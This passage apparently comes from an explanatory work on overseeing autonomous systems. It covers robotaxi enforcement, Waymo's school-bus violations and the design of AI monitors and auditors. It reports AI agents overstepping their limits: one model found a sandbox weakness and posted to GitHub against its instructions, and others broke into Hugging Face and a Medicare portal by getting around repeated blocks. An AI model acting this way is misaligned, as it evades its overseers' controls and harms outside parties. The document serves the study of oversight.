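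The Etzionis reply that users could correct the bot or override it. They also suggest that a person could use it to resist temptation, for example by having it tell the car to refuse an override during a fit of road rage. This is probably the most attractive use of an ethics bot, but by suggesting it they concede the objection. Someone who wants protection from their own behaviour has values that the behaviour doesn't reveal, so the bot would have to ask what those values are.

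A user's values may also be bad. The Etzionis accept that a selfish person's bot would shop for the lowest price and ignore allegations that a seller's workers are in danger. They argue that the law handles the values a community insists on, and ethics bots handle only what the law leaves to individuals. This works fairly well for donations to charity but less well on the road, where one person's choices affect others. A car that has learned never to let anyone merge may break no law, but the other drivers didn't agree to its owner's values. As an overseer, the bot could alert the owner that the car had departed from those values, but it couldn't alert anyone that the values themselves were wrong.

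### Should a passenger be able to break the rules?

In *Keeping AI Legal*, Etzioni and Etzioni imagine passengers who see people trapped in a burning car at the side of the road. Without an override, the passengers' own car will drive on. Etzioni and Etzioni also think passengers should be able to slow down to enjoy the scenery, or exceed the speed limit to reach a hospital. Opponents answer that drunk or angry passengers would abuse an override. Letting any passenger interfere would also take away some of the safety that cars gain by coordinating their movements.

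The Etzionis reply that free societies rarely stop people from modifying their own tools, and mostly punish misuse afterwards. They also propose a compromise in which a program assesses each override. It would normally let the passenger take charge, but would pull the car over if the passenger then did something dangerous.

Two of their three examples don't require breaking any rule. A passenger who wants to help at a crash or look at the view only needs the car to stop or slow down where that is safe, so a maker can offer this without letting anyone speed. The hospital example is harder because, to assess that override, the program would have to judge whether the emergency is real and how much extra risk to other people it justifies, which is another open standard. In a robotaxi, calling an ambulance seems better. Punishing misuse afterwards is also harder when the passenger isn't legally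 the driver, and the car would at least have to record who ordered what.

### If every violation came to light

Better checking may also be unwelcome. Etzioni and Etzioni argue that societies tolerate much minor lawbreaking because nearly everyone does some of it, and that courts restrict searches partly to stop the police from "fishing" for any offence they can find. Smart devices make such fishing easy. The Etzionis' example is the Domain Awareness System, which Microsoft and New York City introduced in 2012. It combines information from cameras, licence-plate readers and other sensors across the city, and keeps it for five years or more.

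This reason for leniency doesn't apply to a robotaxi's operational program. Nobody's liberty is at stake if a regulator learns of every illegal U-turn in a fleet, and the company can correct the whole fleet with one update. Strict enforcement might still be unwise where legislators wrote a rule expecting it to be enforced loosely, but changing the rule is then the better remedy.

The sensors that check the car also record people. At about 4 a.m. on 3 September 2026, a Waymo in San Francisco pulled over after the company detected what it called a violation of its terms of service involving a firearm. Police arrested two juveniles and found a loaded rifle, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pulls over, calls cops on juvenile riders who had 'ghost gun'* (2026). Few people would object to calling the police about a loaded rifle, but in July Waymo had also contacted them about two teenagers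 who were drinking alcohol and shooting toy guns in the back of a car. The company can detect much smaller offences too, and passengers have no say in which ones it acts on.

The Etzionis would require localised devices such as street cameras and toll booths to erase their data after a short time, with exceptions for cases such as a terrorist attack. They would also restrict the analysis of combined personal data, and use oversight programs to check that surveillance programs follow these rules. Early erasure would protect passers-by but destroy evidence that auditors may need years later, as with the refused loans. For traffic violations, a company could reduce this conflict by keeping the car's speed, position and signals for years and deleting the video of people early. This won't always work, because the video may be the only way to tell whether a pedestrian was in the crosswalk.

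### Whom California cites

California's Assembly Bill 1777 created notices of noncompliance, which go to the manufacturer of a driverless car. A DMV spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that the manufacturer is responsible for correcting the car's behaviour. An officer therefore doesn't need to find out whether a programmer, a remote operator or something the software learned caused the violation.

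Under a California DMV memo, an officer who stops a driverless car may tell its remote operator that a notice is coming and leave the notice with the car's registration papers. If the officer sees a violation but doesn't stop the car, the notice goes to the manufacturer's address. The memo attaches no fine to the violation, so the notice is not quite a traffic ticket. Land Line, a trucking magazine, reported critics' complaint that the law doesn't specify what happens to a company that receives a notice or fails to pass one on. Under the memo, however, a company that misses the deadline for passing on a notice may have its permit restricted, suspended or revoked.

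Parking is a simpler case. San Francisco gave Waymo more than 8,300 parking tickets between January 2025 and 19 July 2026, with fines of nearly $1 million, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). That is about $120 a ticket, which a large company can treat as a cost of business. Annual tickets rose from 589 in 2024 to 4,178 in 2025, but Waymo's service also grew, so the rise doesn't prove that fines have no effect.

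Notices are meant to work by giving the DMV information. Phil Ting, who wrote the bill, said that with enough data the department could track safety better and adjust permits (California Assembly Democratic Caucus, 2024). Companies must now also report their mileage, and monthly reporting was due to begin on 26 August (California DMV, 2026). The department could therefore calculate notices per million miles, although a high figure might only mean that the local police were watching closely. It is unclear how often officers have used the notices so far. State senator Dave Cortese told CBS News that the new rules may not change companies' operations dramatically in the short term, while Ahmed Banafa, an engineering professor, thought they would force companies to improve.

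The toughest action of 2026 came through permits. In November, the DMV barred Waymo from freeways, citing repeated incursions into construction zones rather than the number of notices. In one incursion, three cars entered a closed section of US 101. According to CBS News, these incidents happened even though the department had already imposed a restriction and Waymo had taken corrective action after similar incidents in May. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its corrections work.

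On 30 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Cortese's Senate Bill 1246, which adds local penalties for driverless cars that block emergency operations, according to The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). Most of the law's requirements take effect on 1 July 2028.

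## Robotaxis and stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Obeying this rule takes much less judgment than driving with due care, and there are few exceptions. In Texas, a driver coming the other way may pass only if a median separates the lanes, according to FOX 7 Austin's *All Austin ISD buses will have stop-arm cameras for 2025-26 school year*.

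Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly broke this rule in Atlanta and Austin. The dates below come mainly from The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025), FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* and federal filings. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety, and the NTSB is the board that investigated the crash in Tempe.

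| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | First of six violations that Atlanta's schools report by 11 November |
| August | First of 19 violations in Austin by 14 November |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an inquiry |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs corrected software across its fleet |
| 1 December | 20th violation in Austin |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 11, 13 and 19 December | Three more violations in Austin |
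| 12 and 14 January 2026 | Two more violations in Austin |
| 23 January | The NTSB opens an investigation |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens a recall query into 2,895 vehicles |

### How the violations came to light

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street on the right of a stopped school bus. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and down the other side past the extended stop arm, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports that Waymo said the bus was blocking the driveway its car was leaving and that the lights and stop sign were not visible. A local television station aired a video, and NHTSA opened its inquiry because of the coverage. The agency reasoned that a fleet driving about two million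 miles a week had probably done the same before.

No bus driver in Austin had reported a Waymo. The school district's police checked their camera footage after the news from Atlanta, assistant chief Travis Pickford explained in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. All 519 of the district's buses carry cameras from the company BusPatrol, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. BusPatrol's software flags possible violations, and its staff discard those that don't look like offences under Texas law. District police then watch the remaining videos and mail a $300 citation for each violation they confirm. Because the citation goes to the vehicle's registered owner, they didn't face San Bruno's problem of having no driver to cite. Atlanta's police likewise mailed Waymo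 six notices with $1,000 fines, even though, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, the city's courts can't process a citation from an officer who sees a driverless car break the law.

The number of recorded violations depends partly on the detector. On the same buses, the district's previous system detected 0.17 violations per bus per day and BusPatrol's detected 0.37, according to BusPatrol's *How Austin ISD Gained Greater Visibility into Dangerous Driving Around School Buses*. If the extra detections were real, the old system missed more than half of the violations that the new one found. The comparison is BusPatrol's own, from an advertisement, and the company receives 35% of the fines. But a police officer has to confirm each citation.

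So Austin did use AI to catch an AI's violations, though not in the way the Etzionis imagined. BusPatrol's software monitors every vehicle that passes a bus and has no connection with Waymo's operational program. The software reduced the work of covering 519 buses, but the old system had also found violations, and a person could judge each video without knowing how the car worked. A camera that Waymo didn't control and a clear rule mattered more. The cameras were also in the right place, because every Austin bus carried its own to the places where this violation could happen. An inspector drawing random minutes from two million miles of driving a week would have seen very few stopped school buses.

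Few other traffic rules are monitored by cameras like those on school buses, so Waymo's fleet could break a less conspicuous rule just as often without anyone outside the company having a record of it.

### A fault that one release introduced

The cameras showed what the cars did, but Waymo's engineers had to find out why. The company described the cause in a filing to the regulator, NHTSA (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. This did not cause the problem until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the road.

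This supports the Etzionis' third premise in its simpler form. A new release made a previously harmless feature cause violations, so an inspector's approval of that feature in July would have been out of date by September.

Waymo's own monitoring also worked, at least in part. It detected an incident on 22 September that led to no citation, in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. In October, engineers noticed that such events had become more frequent and traced the cause. On 30 October, a safety committee decided to install a correction without waiting for the next regular release. It is unclear from the filing whether the company would have moved as quickly without the video from Atlanta. NHTSA later asked how Waymo had first learned of each incident.

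The fault explains only some of the violations. Waymo attributed 12 citations to it, all between 25 September and 14 November. The two school districts had counted 25 violations by then. Atlanta's first case was in May, three months before the faulty release. There must have been at least one other cause of Waymo's cars passing stopped buses, and correcting this fault would not necessarily remove it. The November update also changed how the cars behave around school buses in other ways, but the filing doesn't describe them.

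### What happened on 12 January 2026

The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), reconstructs one of the later violations from video. At about 7:55 on a clear, dry morning, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no median. The bus's red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out.

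1. An empty Waymo coming the other way stopped for the bus. It was the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three cars passed the bus from behind, in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo sent a question to a remote assistant: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car, travelling in the same direction as the Waymo, passed the bus.
5. The remote assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
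6. The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

Nobody was hurt. Six vehicles passed the bus, and people were driving five of them.

The second of the four steps of oversight failed. The car had registered the bus and stopped, so the first step had gone at least partly right. The law required the car to stay there only if the bus's signals were active, and the person whose job was to recognise that they were got it wrong. The fourth step, intervention, then turned a lawful stop into a violation. A single wrong answer was enough to release the car, and nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that anyone or anything checked it.

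The NTSB hasn't yet explained why the assistant answered as they did. The assistant may have been careless, or may have had a poor picture, too little time or a misleading view of the lights. Automation bias is not an obvious explanation, since the car had stopped and the assistant overrode it. The job also differed from Mackworth's long watch, because the assistant only had to answer one question about a stationary bus.

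The third step, responsibility, is still unresolved. Waymo receives the citation whatever the cause, which is enough for a fine but not for working out what to repair. The assistant gave the wrong answer, but other people wrote the question, chose what the assistant would see and decided that one "No" was enough. According to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, the NTSB expected its investigation to take 12 to 14 months, so it may not determine a probable cause until early 2027.

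The incident is good evidence that having a person in the loop doesn't guarantee a correct decision, even on a simple question. But it doesn't show how often remote assistants make this mistake, which would require knowing how many such questions they answer and how many they get right. An error rate of one in 50 would be alarming, while one in 50,000 might be better than any program could achieve.

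### Are the cars worse than human drivers?

In January 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company's cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters a week across the country and that none of the violations had led to a collision. He said he was confident that the cars did better around school buses than human drivers.

The lack of collisions proves very little. A survey counted more than 8,500 illegal passings of school buses in Texas in a single day, according to BusPatrol, or about 1.5 million over a 180-day school year at that rate. Vehicles other than the buses killed 36 children near school buses nationwide from 2014 to 2023, according to NHTSA figures that FOX 7 Austin quotes. Even if all those deaths had happened in Texas, that would be roughly one for every 400,000 illegal passings. Waymo's 31 known violations in the two cities would almost certainly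 have killed nobody even if reckless people had been driving.

Not all of the violations were harmless technicalities. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* reports that children were visible in seven of 22 recordings from the city. In one case, according to a letter the school district's lawyers sent Waymo on 20 November (Austin ISD, 2025), a Waymo drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Waymo pointed out in its recall filing that the sensors its cars use to avoid pedestrians kept working as they passed the buses. That is reassuring given the company's low rate of injuries to pedestrians, but the rate covers all driving and can't show how the cars behave when a child runs out from behind a bus.

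According to the district's figures, Austin had issued more than 7,000 citations for passing school buses by mid-January, and 24 of them, about 0.3%, went to Waymo. Pickford admitted that this looked like "a small drop in the bucket", but Waymo's cars are also a small part of Austin's traffic. They had a lower citation rate than other vehicles only if they made up more than about one in 290 of the vehicles that met a stopped school bus.

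A fair comparison therefore requires knowing how many times Waymos and human drivers each encountered a stopped bus with its signals on, in the same city over the same months. Neither number is public. The bus cameras produce citations for vehicles that pass, but no count of those that stop. Waymo's "thousands" of encounters are national and may include moving buses, while the known violations come from only two cities. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus. Waymo's safety board also looked at how often people pass buses illegally before it decided on the recall, but the filing gives no numbers.

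Pickford also noted that about 98% of people who received a citation in the first semester didn't receive a second, while Waymo kept getting them. "The Waymos were not learning," he told The Texas Tribune (2026). This is an unfair comparison of driving skill because it treats a whole fleet as one driver. If a fleet of 200 cars (an invented number) received 25 citations, at least 175 of the cars would have none. His complaint is fair when applied to Waymo's failure to fix the problem, since one fix can reach the whole fleet. Waymo paid every citation on time, so someone at the company knew about them.

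Even the trend among human drivers is uncertain. School Transportation News reports that violations fell from between 10,000 and 12,000 a year to a little over 7,000, and Waymo congratulated the district on the reduction. But Pickford's figure of 7,000 appears to cover only August to mid-January. If so, the full-year number would be well above 10,000, and there may have been no reduction.

### Did the repair work?

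On 5 November, Waymo wrote to the district that it had made software updates to resolve the problem. Cameras recorded five more violations after the letter, and on 20 November the district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA, Topka (2025) asked whether Waymo would comply and whether it planned a recall. Waymo filed the recall but refused to stop during those hours. The five violations are weak evidence against the repair, because the last happened on 14 November and Waymo didn't finish installing the repair until the 17th. They do show that Waymo reassured the district too early.

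That doesn't explain the violation on 1 December. By then every affected car had the correction, and the bus had been standing with its lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. Peña nevertheless said in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) that the updates had made the cars better than human drivers in this respect. That could be true even if the cars still sometimes break the rule, but it is unclear how much the updates improved them.

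In early December, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and the company brought two cars for a four-hour test. Waymo's cars committed more violations afterwards. A test like this can show whether a car recognises various patterns of lights, but it can't reproduce every street layout or the effect of a wrong answer from a remote worker in Michigan.

The dates of the violations allow a rough check of whether the repair worked. From August to mid-November, cameras in Austin recorded about 1.5 violations a week. The table compares the number of violations expected later at that rate with the number the cameras recorded, allowing about three weeks for school holidays. This assumes that the 14 January incident was the last of the 25 citations The Texas Tribune counted in March.

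| Period | School weeks | Expected at the old rate | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 November to 14 January | about 5 | about 8 | 6 |
| 15 January to 9 March | about 7 | about 10 | 0 |

Even if the repair had changed nothing, there was roughly a one-in-three chance of six or fewer violations in the first period. The camera counts are therefore not clear evidence that the November update helped, although it may have if Waymo's cars were meeting more buses by then. Zero violations after mid-January would be very unlikely at the old rate, even allowing for some clustering, so something probably changed. It may have been a later release, new instructions for remote assistants or different routes, but the public record doesn't show which.

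NHTSA is now examining the same question with more data. In its recall query, RQ26006, it says "a majority" of the incidents it identified in its first inquiry happened after 17 November 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the public counts of 25 violations in the two cities before that date and six in Austin afterwards. Either NHTSA knows of many later incidents that the districts haven't reported, or it left out many of the earlier ones. An outsider can't tell which of these is true, because the filing lists eight citations from Austin but the total is confidential.

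Having most of the incidents fall after the repair also doesn't show that the incident rate failed to drop. The later period may have been longer, or the fleet may have met more buses in it, so each car could still have become safer. NHTSA has not found that the repair failed. In a recall query, the agency asks whether a remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, though the query can end in a demand for a new or wider recall.

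Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026". That could be true even if most of NHTSA's incidents came after the repair, since they could have happened between November and March. Months of term time without a citation would be strong evidence that violations no longer happened at the old rate in Austin, where every bus has cameras, but very weak evidence in a city whose buses have none.

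A district with cameras could have tested the repair quickly. At the old rate of 1.5 violations a week, two school weeks without one would have been enough to reject that rate with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. Showing that violations had become rare would take much longer and would also require counting encounters with stopped buses. Somebody would also have to sort the remaining violations by cause. Even if Waymo had completely stopped its software from moving off to get out of a bus's way, the car on East Oltorf Street would still have driven on when a person told it that the signals were off.

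## Programs that watch a device while it acts

The cameras on Austin's school buses gave the police evidence for a citation, but they couldn't keep a Waymo stopped while children crossed the road. To do that, an oversight program has to check the car's actions as they happen and have some control over its brakes. Gaube and colleagues call this real-time oversight and distinguish it from systemic oversight, in which developers study a system's behaviour over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign it.

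### From a reading to a response

A monitoring program repeats four steps:

1. It collects data, such as a car's speed and position or the commands that a software agent wants to run.
2. It compares the data with a rule, or uses a model to score how suspicious they look.
3. It checks the result against a threshold.
4. If the result crosses the threshold, it logs the event, alerts a person, pauses the device or stops it.

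A monitor in a car could use Mobileye's formula for the minimum following distance as its rule. Suppose the monitor reads the radar ten times a second, and the car is travelling at 20 metres per second behind another car at the same speed. With a braking rate of 6 m/s², the formula gives a minimum of about 18 metres. When the gap falls to 17 metres, the monitor brakes, regardless of why the operational program let the gap shrink.

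A single radar reading may be wrong, though, and braking hard for an obstacle that isn't there could cause a rear-end collision. The designer could require five low readings in a row. That would remove most stray errors, but the car would travel eight metres in the 0.4 seconds it takes. Uber accepted a longer delay in Tempe, where its system held back the brakes for one second.

One example from software is Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, which works in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with limited access to files and the internet. Until April 2026, users had to either approve each action that would cross the sandbox's boundary or give the agent full access. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a third option, in which a separate agent approves or denies these actions. OpenAI's list of what triggers a review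 includes editing a file outside the permitted folders, making a blocked network request and visiting a new website. Actions that the sandbox already allows run without review.

So an AI model judges only the actions that would cross a fixed boundary. OpenAI reports that sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than with manual approval, and that the reviewing agent approves around 99% of requests. Like the 97% approval rate among Claude Code's users, this rate doesn't measure whether the reviewer catches the dangerous requests. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the product's documentation, warns that the reviewer can make mistakes, especially in unusual contexts, and doesn't guarantee security.

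### Rules, anomalies and sequences

A fixed-rule monitor compares a measurement with a preset limit. Examples include the following-distance monitor and a geofence, a digital boundary that keeps a drone out of an airport's airspace. These monitors are fast and inexpensive, and anyone can find out afterwards which rule set them off. But they catch only the problems their designers anticipated, so a geofence around an airport won't stop a drone from hovering outside someone's bedroom window.

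An anomaly detector learns from past records what normal operation looks like and flags departures from it. If a drone's motor usually draws between 9 and 11 amps in level flight (invented numbers), a reading of 15 is suspicious even if nobody knows the cause. This can catch failures that nobody predicted. But unusual behaviour often isn't a violation, as when a car swerves around a mattress on the freeway. The detector may also miss violations that are common in its records. Tesla programmed its software to roll through stop signs, so a detector that learned from those cars' records might have treated rolling stops as normal.

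An AI model can also read an agent's instructions and the record of everything the agent has done so far, and judge where its actions are heading. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI turned to this method after trouble with a model trained to work alone for very long periods. In one internal test, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post the results only on Slack, an office messaging service, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted on GitHub.

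Submitting code to GitHub is normal for a programming agent, but here an earlier instruction made it a violation. A monitor that looks at one action at a time may not have access to that instruction. OpenAI concluded that each step in a long session can look acceptable even when the steps together lead to an outcome that nobody would have approved.

Of these monitors, only a model that judges sequences could plausibly apply an open standard such as due care. It is also the slowest and most expensive, and its decisions to flag one session and not another are hard to explain. If it relies on what the agent writes about its own reasoning, it will also be affected by the decline in monitorability that OpenAI reported for Astra.

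A company has good reason to both restrict what its agents can do and monitor them. Some people think companies should restrict agents instead of monitoring them, but Srikumar and Nguyen respond that restrictions work only against failures somebody predicted, and that monitoring exists for the rest. The GitHub case supports them, since OpenAI had restricted the model and it got out anyway. But a sandbox that holds for an hour is still useful if a monitor detects the attempts to leave it.

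### Checking the alerts twice

The program in the earlier calculation, with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate, raised 900 true alerts and 49,950 false ones from a million decisions. Suppose a second, stronger checker examines those alerts and keeps 90% of the true ones and 1% of the false ones.

| | True alerts | False alerts | Precision | Human review at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
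| First checker alone | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% | about 1,700 hours |
| Both checkers | 810 | about 500 | 62% | about 44 hours |

The second checker discards 90 true alerts, but people may still catch more violations with it than without it. When Jeremy Wolfe's volunteers searched pictures for targets, they missed far fewer when targets were common. If reviewers of alerts had the same error rates, they would recognise about 630 of the 900 true alerts without the second checker and about 750 of the remaining 810 with it. Reviewing alerts isn't the same as searching pictures, so this improvement is possible but not established.

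The 62% precision depends on the two checkers making independent errors. If they tend to wrongly flag the same lawful decisions, the second checker might keep 10% of the false alerts instead of 1%, and precision would fall to 14%.

A single score for a monitor can hide this improvement. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI researchers multiply a monitor's sensitivity by the share of harmless cases it doesn't flag, so a monitor that flags cases by coin toss scores 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. On this measure the first checker scores 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86, and the two together score only 0.81, because the measure doesn't account for how rare violations are. It is a reasonable way to compare monitors in a laboratory, but a company can't use it to work out how many people it needs to review the alerts.

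Checking in two stages also saves computing power. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic's classifiers for detecting policy violations in a model's output at first added 23% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic cut this to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and the expensive analysis only on the small share that looked risky. In the running example, the first checker flags 5.1% of decisions, so a strong check that would add 23% if it ran on every decision adds about 1.2% if it runs only on the flagged ones, plus the cost of the light check.

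Violations that the light check misses never reach the strong check, so it makes sense to set the light check's threshold low and accept more false alarms. Suppose a lower threshold raises the light check's sensitivity to 97% and its false-alarm rate to 15%. After the strong check, 873 true alerts and about 1,500 false ones remain. The company catches 63 more violations, but needs about 35 more hours of human review and three times as much computing for the strong check.

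### When to stop and when to wait

Having a stronger model or a person check an action takes time. A car moving at 20 metres per second travels 30 metres in the second and a half that an alert driver might need to react, and 200 metres if a remote assistant takes ten seconds. A monitor that controls emergency braking therefore has to decide by itself, from a few readings. But if a monitor holds a command to delete a file before it runs, the command can wait overnight for a stronger model and then a person to review it.

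How sure a monitor should be before it stops something depends on what is at stake. Let q be the probability that a flagged action is a violation, H the harm if a violation goes ahead, and C the cost of stopping a lawful action. On average, stopping is worthwhile if:

qH > (1 − q)C

With the first checker alone, q is 1.8%, so an automatic stop makes sense only if a violation does more than about 55 times as much harm as a needless stop. With both checkers, q is 62%, and the stop is worthwhile even if a violation does only two-thirds as much harm as a needless stop. This assumes that the stop comes in time and that stopping a real violation causes no harm itself.

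Whether someone can undo the action matters as well as the time available.

| What the device is doing | Time before harm | Reversible? | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving towards a pedestrian | About a second | No | Brake automatically |
| Sending customer records to an outsider | Seconds | No | Stop automatically, then ask a person |
| Asking to delete the only copy of a file | As long as the monitor holds the command | No | Delay until a person decides |
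| Editing a draft that has saved earlier versions | Days | Yes | Log it and review later |

Designers can often make an action reversible. For example, if the system keeps deleted files in a folder for 30 days, a later review is enough. OpenAI follows a similar principle with its own coding agents, letting developers move quickly on low-risk actions and making higher-risk ones explicit.

Stopping a device can itself be dangerous. A drone that cuts its motors falls, and a car that stops in a freeway lane may be hit from behind. A software agent that stops halfway through a payment may have taken money from one account without adding it to the other. The monitor therefore needs a safe way to stop the device as well as a rule for when to stop it, and the safe way depends on what has gone wrong.

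An automatic safety response can cause serious harm when software misclassifies an event, as it did in a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact. The robotaxi then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after many collisions, but staying still would have been much safer here.

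Waiting for a person has its own risks in a large fleet. One car that pauses for an answer does little harm, but cars that share an operational program may all pause at the same moment across a city. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights in much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some first requested confirmation from a remote assistant. Waymo later said that a surge of these requests delayed the answers, and that the waiting cars added to the congestion.

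### OpenAI's monitors

OpenAI has published more about its monitoring than most companies, though all the figures are self-reported. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in several stages. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (roughly a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass possible problems to larger automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence. The investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

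OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Pausing by default is reasonable for a training run, where a needless pause mostly costs money. But an agent could take hundreds of actions in the hour these two steps allow, so the arrangement works better against slow or reversible harm than against fast harm.

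OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers, though this varies widely between workloads. Anthropic's figure is 1%. Both systems run their more compute-heavy checks only on suspicious cases, but the figures aren't directly comparable because Anthropic's classifiers check a model's output for policy violations, while OpenAI's investigators work through long records of actions.

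Monitoring has expanded quickly. Before August 2026, OpenAI mainly monitored internal use of its most advanced models and their main training runs. It did not monitor every run in which a model used tools such as a web browser. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Since 7 August, the requirement has covered all tool use by Astra. When OpenAI released Astra in September, it extended monitoring to all of the model's tool use for customers, at what it calls "significant compute cost".

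Where a monitor is used can matter more than how accurate it is. In July, during an internal evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that, judging from retrospective tests, the safeguards on the company's public products at the time would have prevented this. If that is right, OpenAI already had adequate safeguards but wasn't using them in the internal evaluation.

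OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when the model is used inside the company, the monitor pages people who can stop the work. When customers use the model, the monitor automatically stops activity that may be unauthorised. People using ChatGPT or Codex may then be able to review the action and continue, but a task that another company's software runs through OpenAI's programming interface simply stops. OpenAI acknowledges that the system will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security. If it stopped an agent halfway through moving a database, the customer would have to sort out the partly moved data.

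OpenAI's descriptions of these systems don't include a sensitivity or a false-alarm rate. The closest thing to an error figure is the result, reported in July, of a test of the monitor for long-running models. OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved and ran the model again with new safeguards. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be of low severity.

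This is encouraging but weak evidence. OpenAI already knew about these failures when it designed the safeguards, so the test provides little information about unfamiliar ones. The model also may not have repeated its earlier misbehaviour in every rerun. The severity ratings are debatable too. One missed action was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to shut down on its machine. It did no damage because it happened to time out before taking effect, which doesn't justify rating the attempt as minor.

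### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, at around 4 to 5 a.m. Canberra time, an agent in an internal OpenAI evaluation broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Its task was to research medical spending. Nobody noticed the breach as it happened. The agent read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament.

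OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, through a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, 29 days later, on 10 September. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed this second delay to "validating and investigating the facts". The email went to a public inbox that the agency checked once a day, and staff first saw it after about 35 hours. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* puts the total time from breach to email at 84 days, counting from the American date of 18 June.

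A monitor could have shortened only the first of these delays. Shortening it might not have prevented the breach, because OpenAI's later targets allowed up to an hour between the system flagging a concern and a pause, and the agent may have finished by then. But the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent had met repeated blocks and got around them before it reached the files. A monitor that treated the early blocks as a warning would have had a better chance of stopping the agent in time.

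It is unclear whether any monitor was watching the evaluation, which may have been among the runs that OpenAI's monitoring didn't yet cover. If a monitor had raised an alert that morning, OpenAI could have warned Services Australia in June about a weakness that needed no password to exploit. Instead, the portal stayed open to anyone else who found the weakness, which only Services Australia could repair.

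## AI help for people who audit the record afterwards

OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching the records of billions of agent runs, which no team of people could have read. An auditing program is an oversight program that searches such records after the event. It can investigate suspicious activity for hours and run tests that would be too slow for a monitor, because it doesn't have to reach a verdict before the device's next action.

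### What an auditing program does

In the case of the refused loans, an auditing program would search the bank's records, find the gap in approval rates and propose explanations, such as that the decisions depended on the applicants' electricity company. It could test that explanation by resubmitting old applications with only the electricity company changed. Its report would list those applications and their outcomes, so that a person could resubmit a few and check whether the decisions changed. Without that evidence, the court would have to trust the auditing program in place of the lending program.

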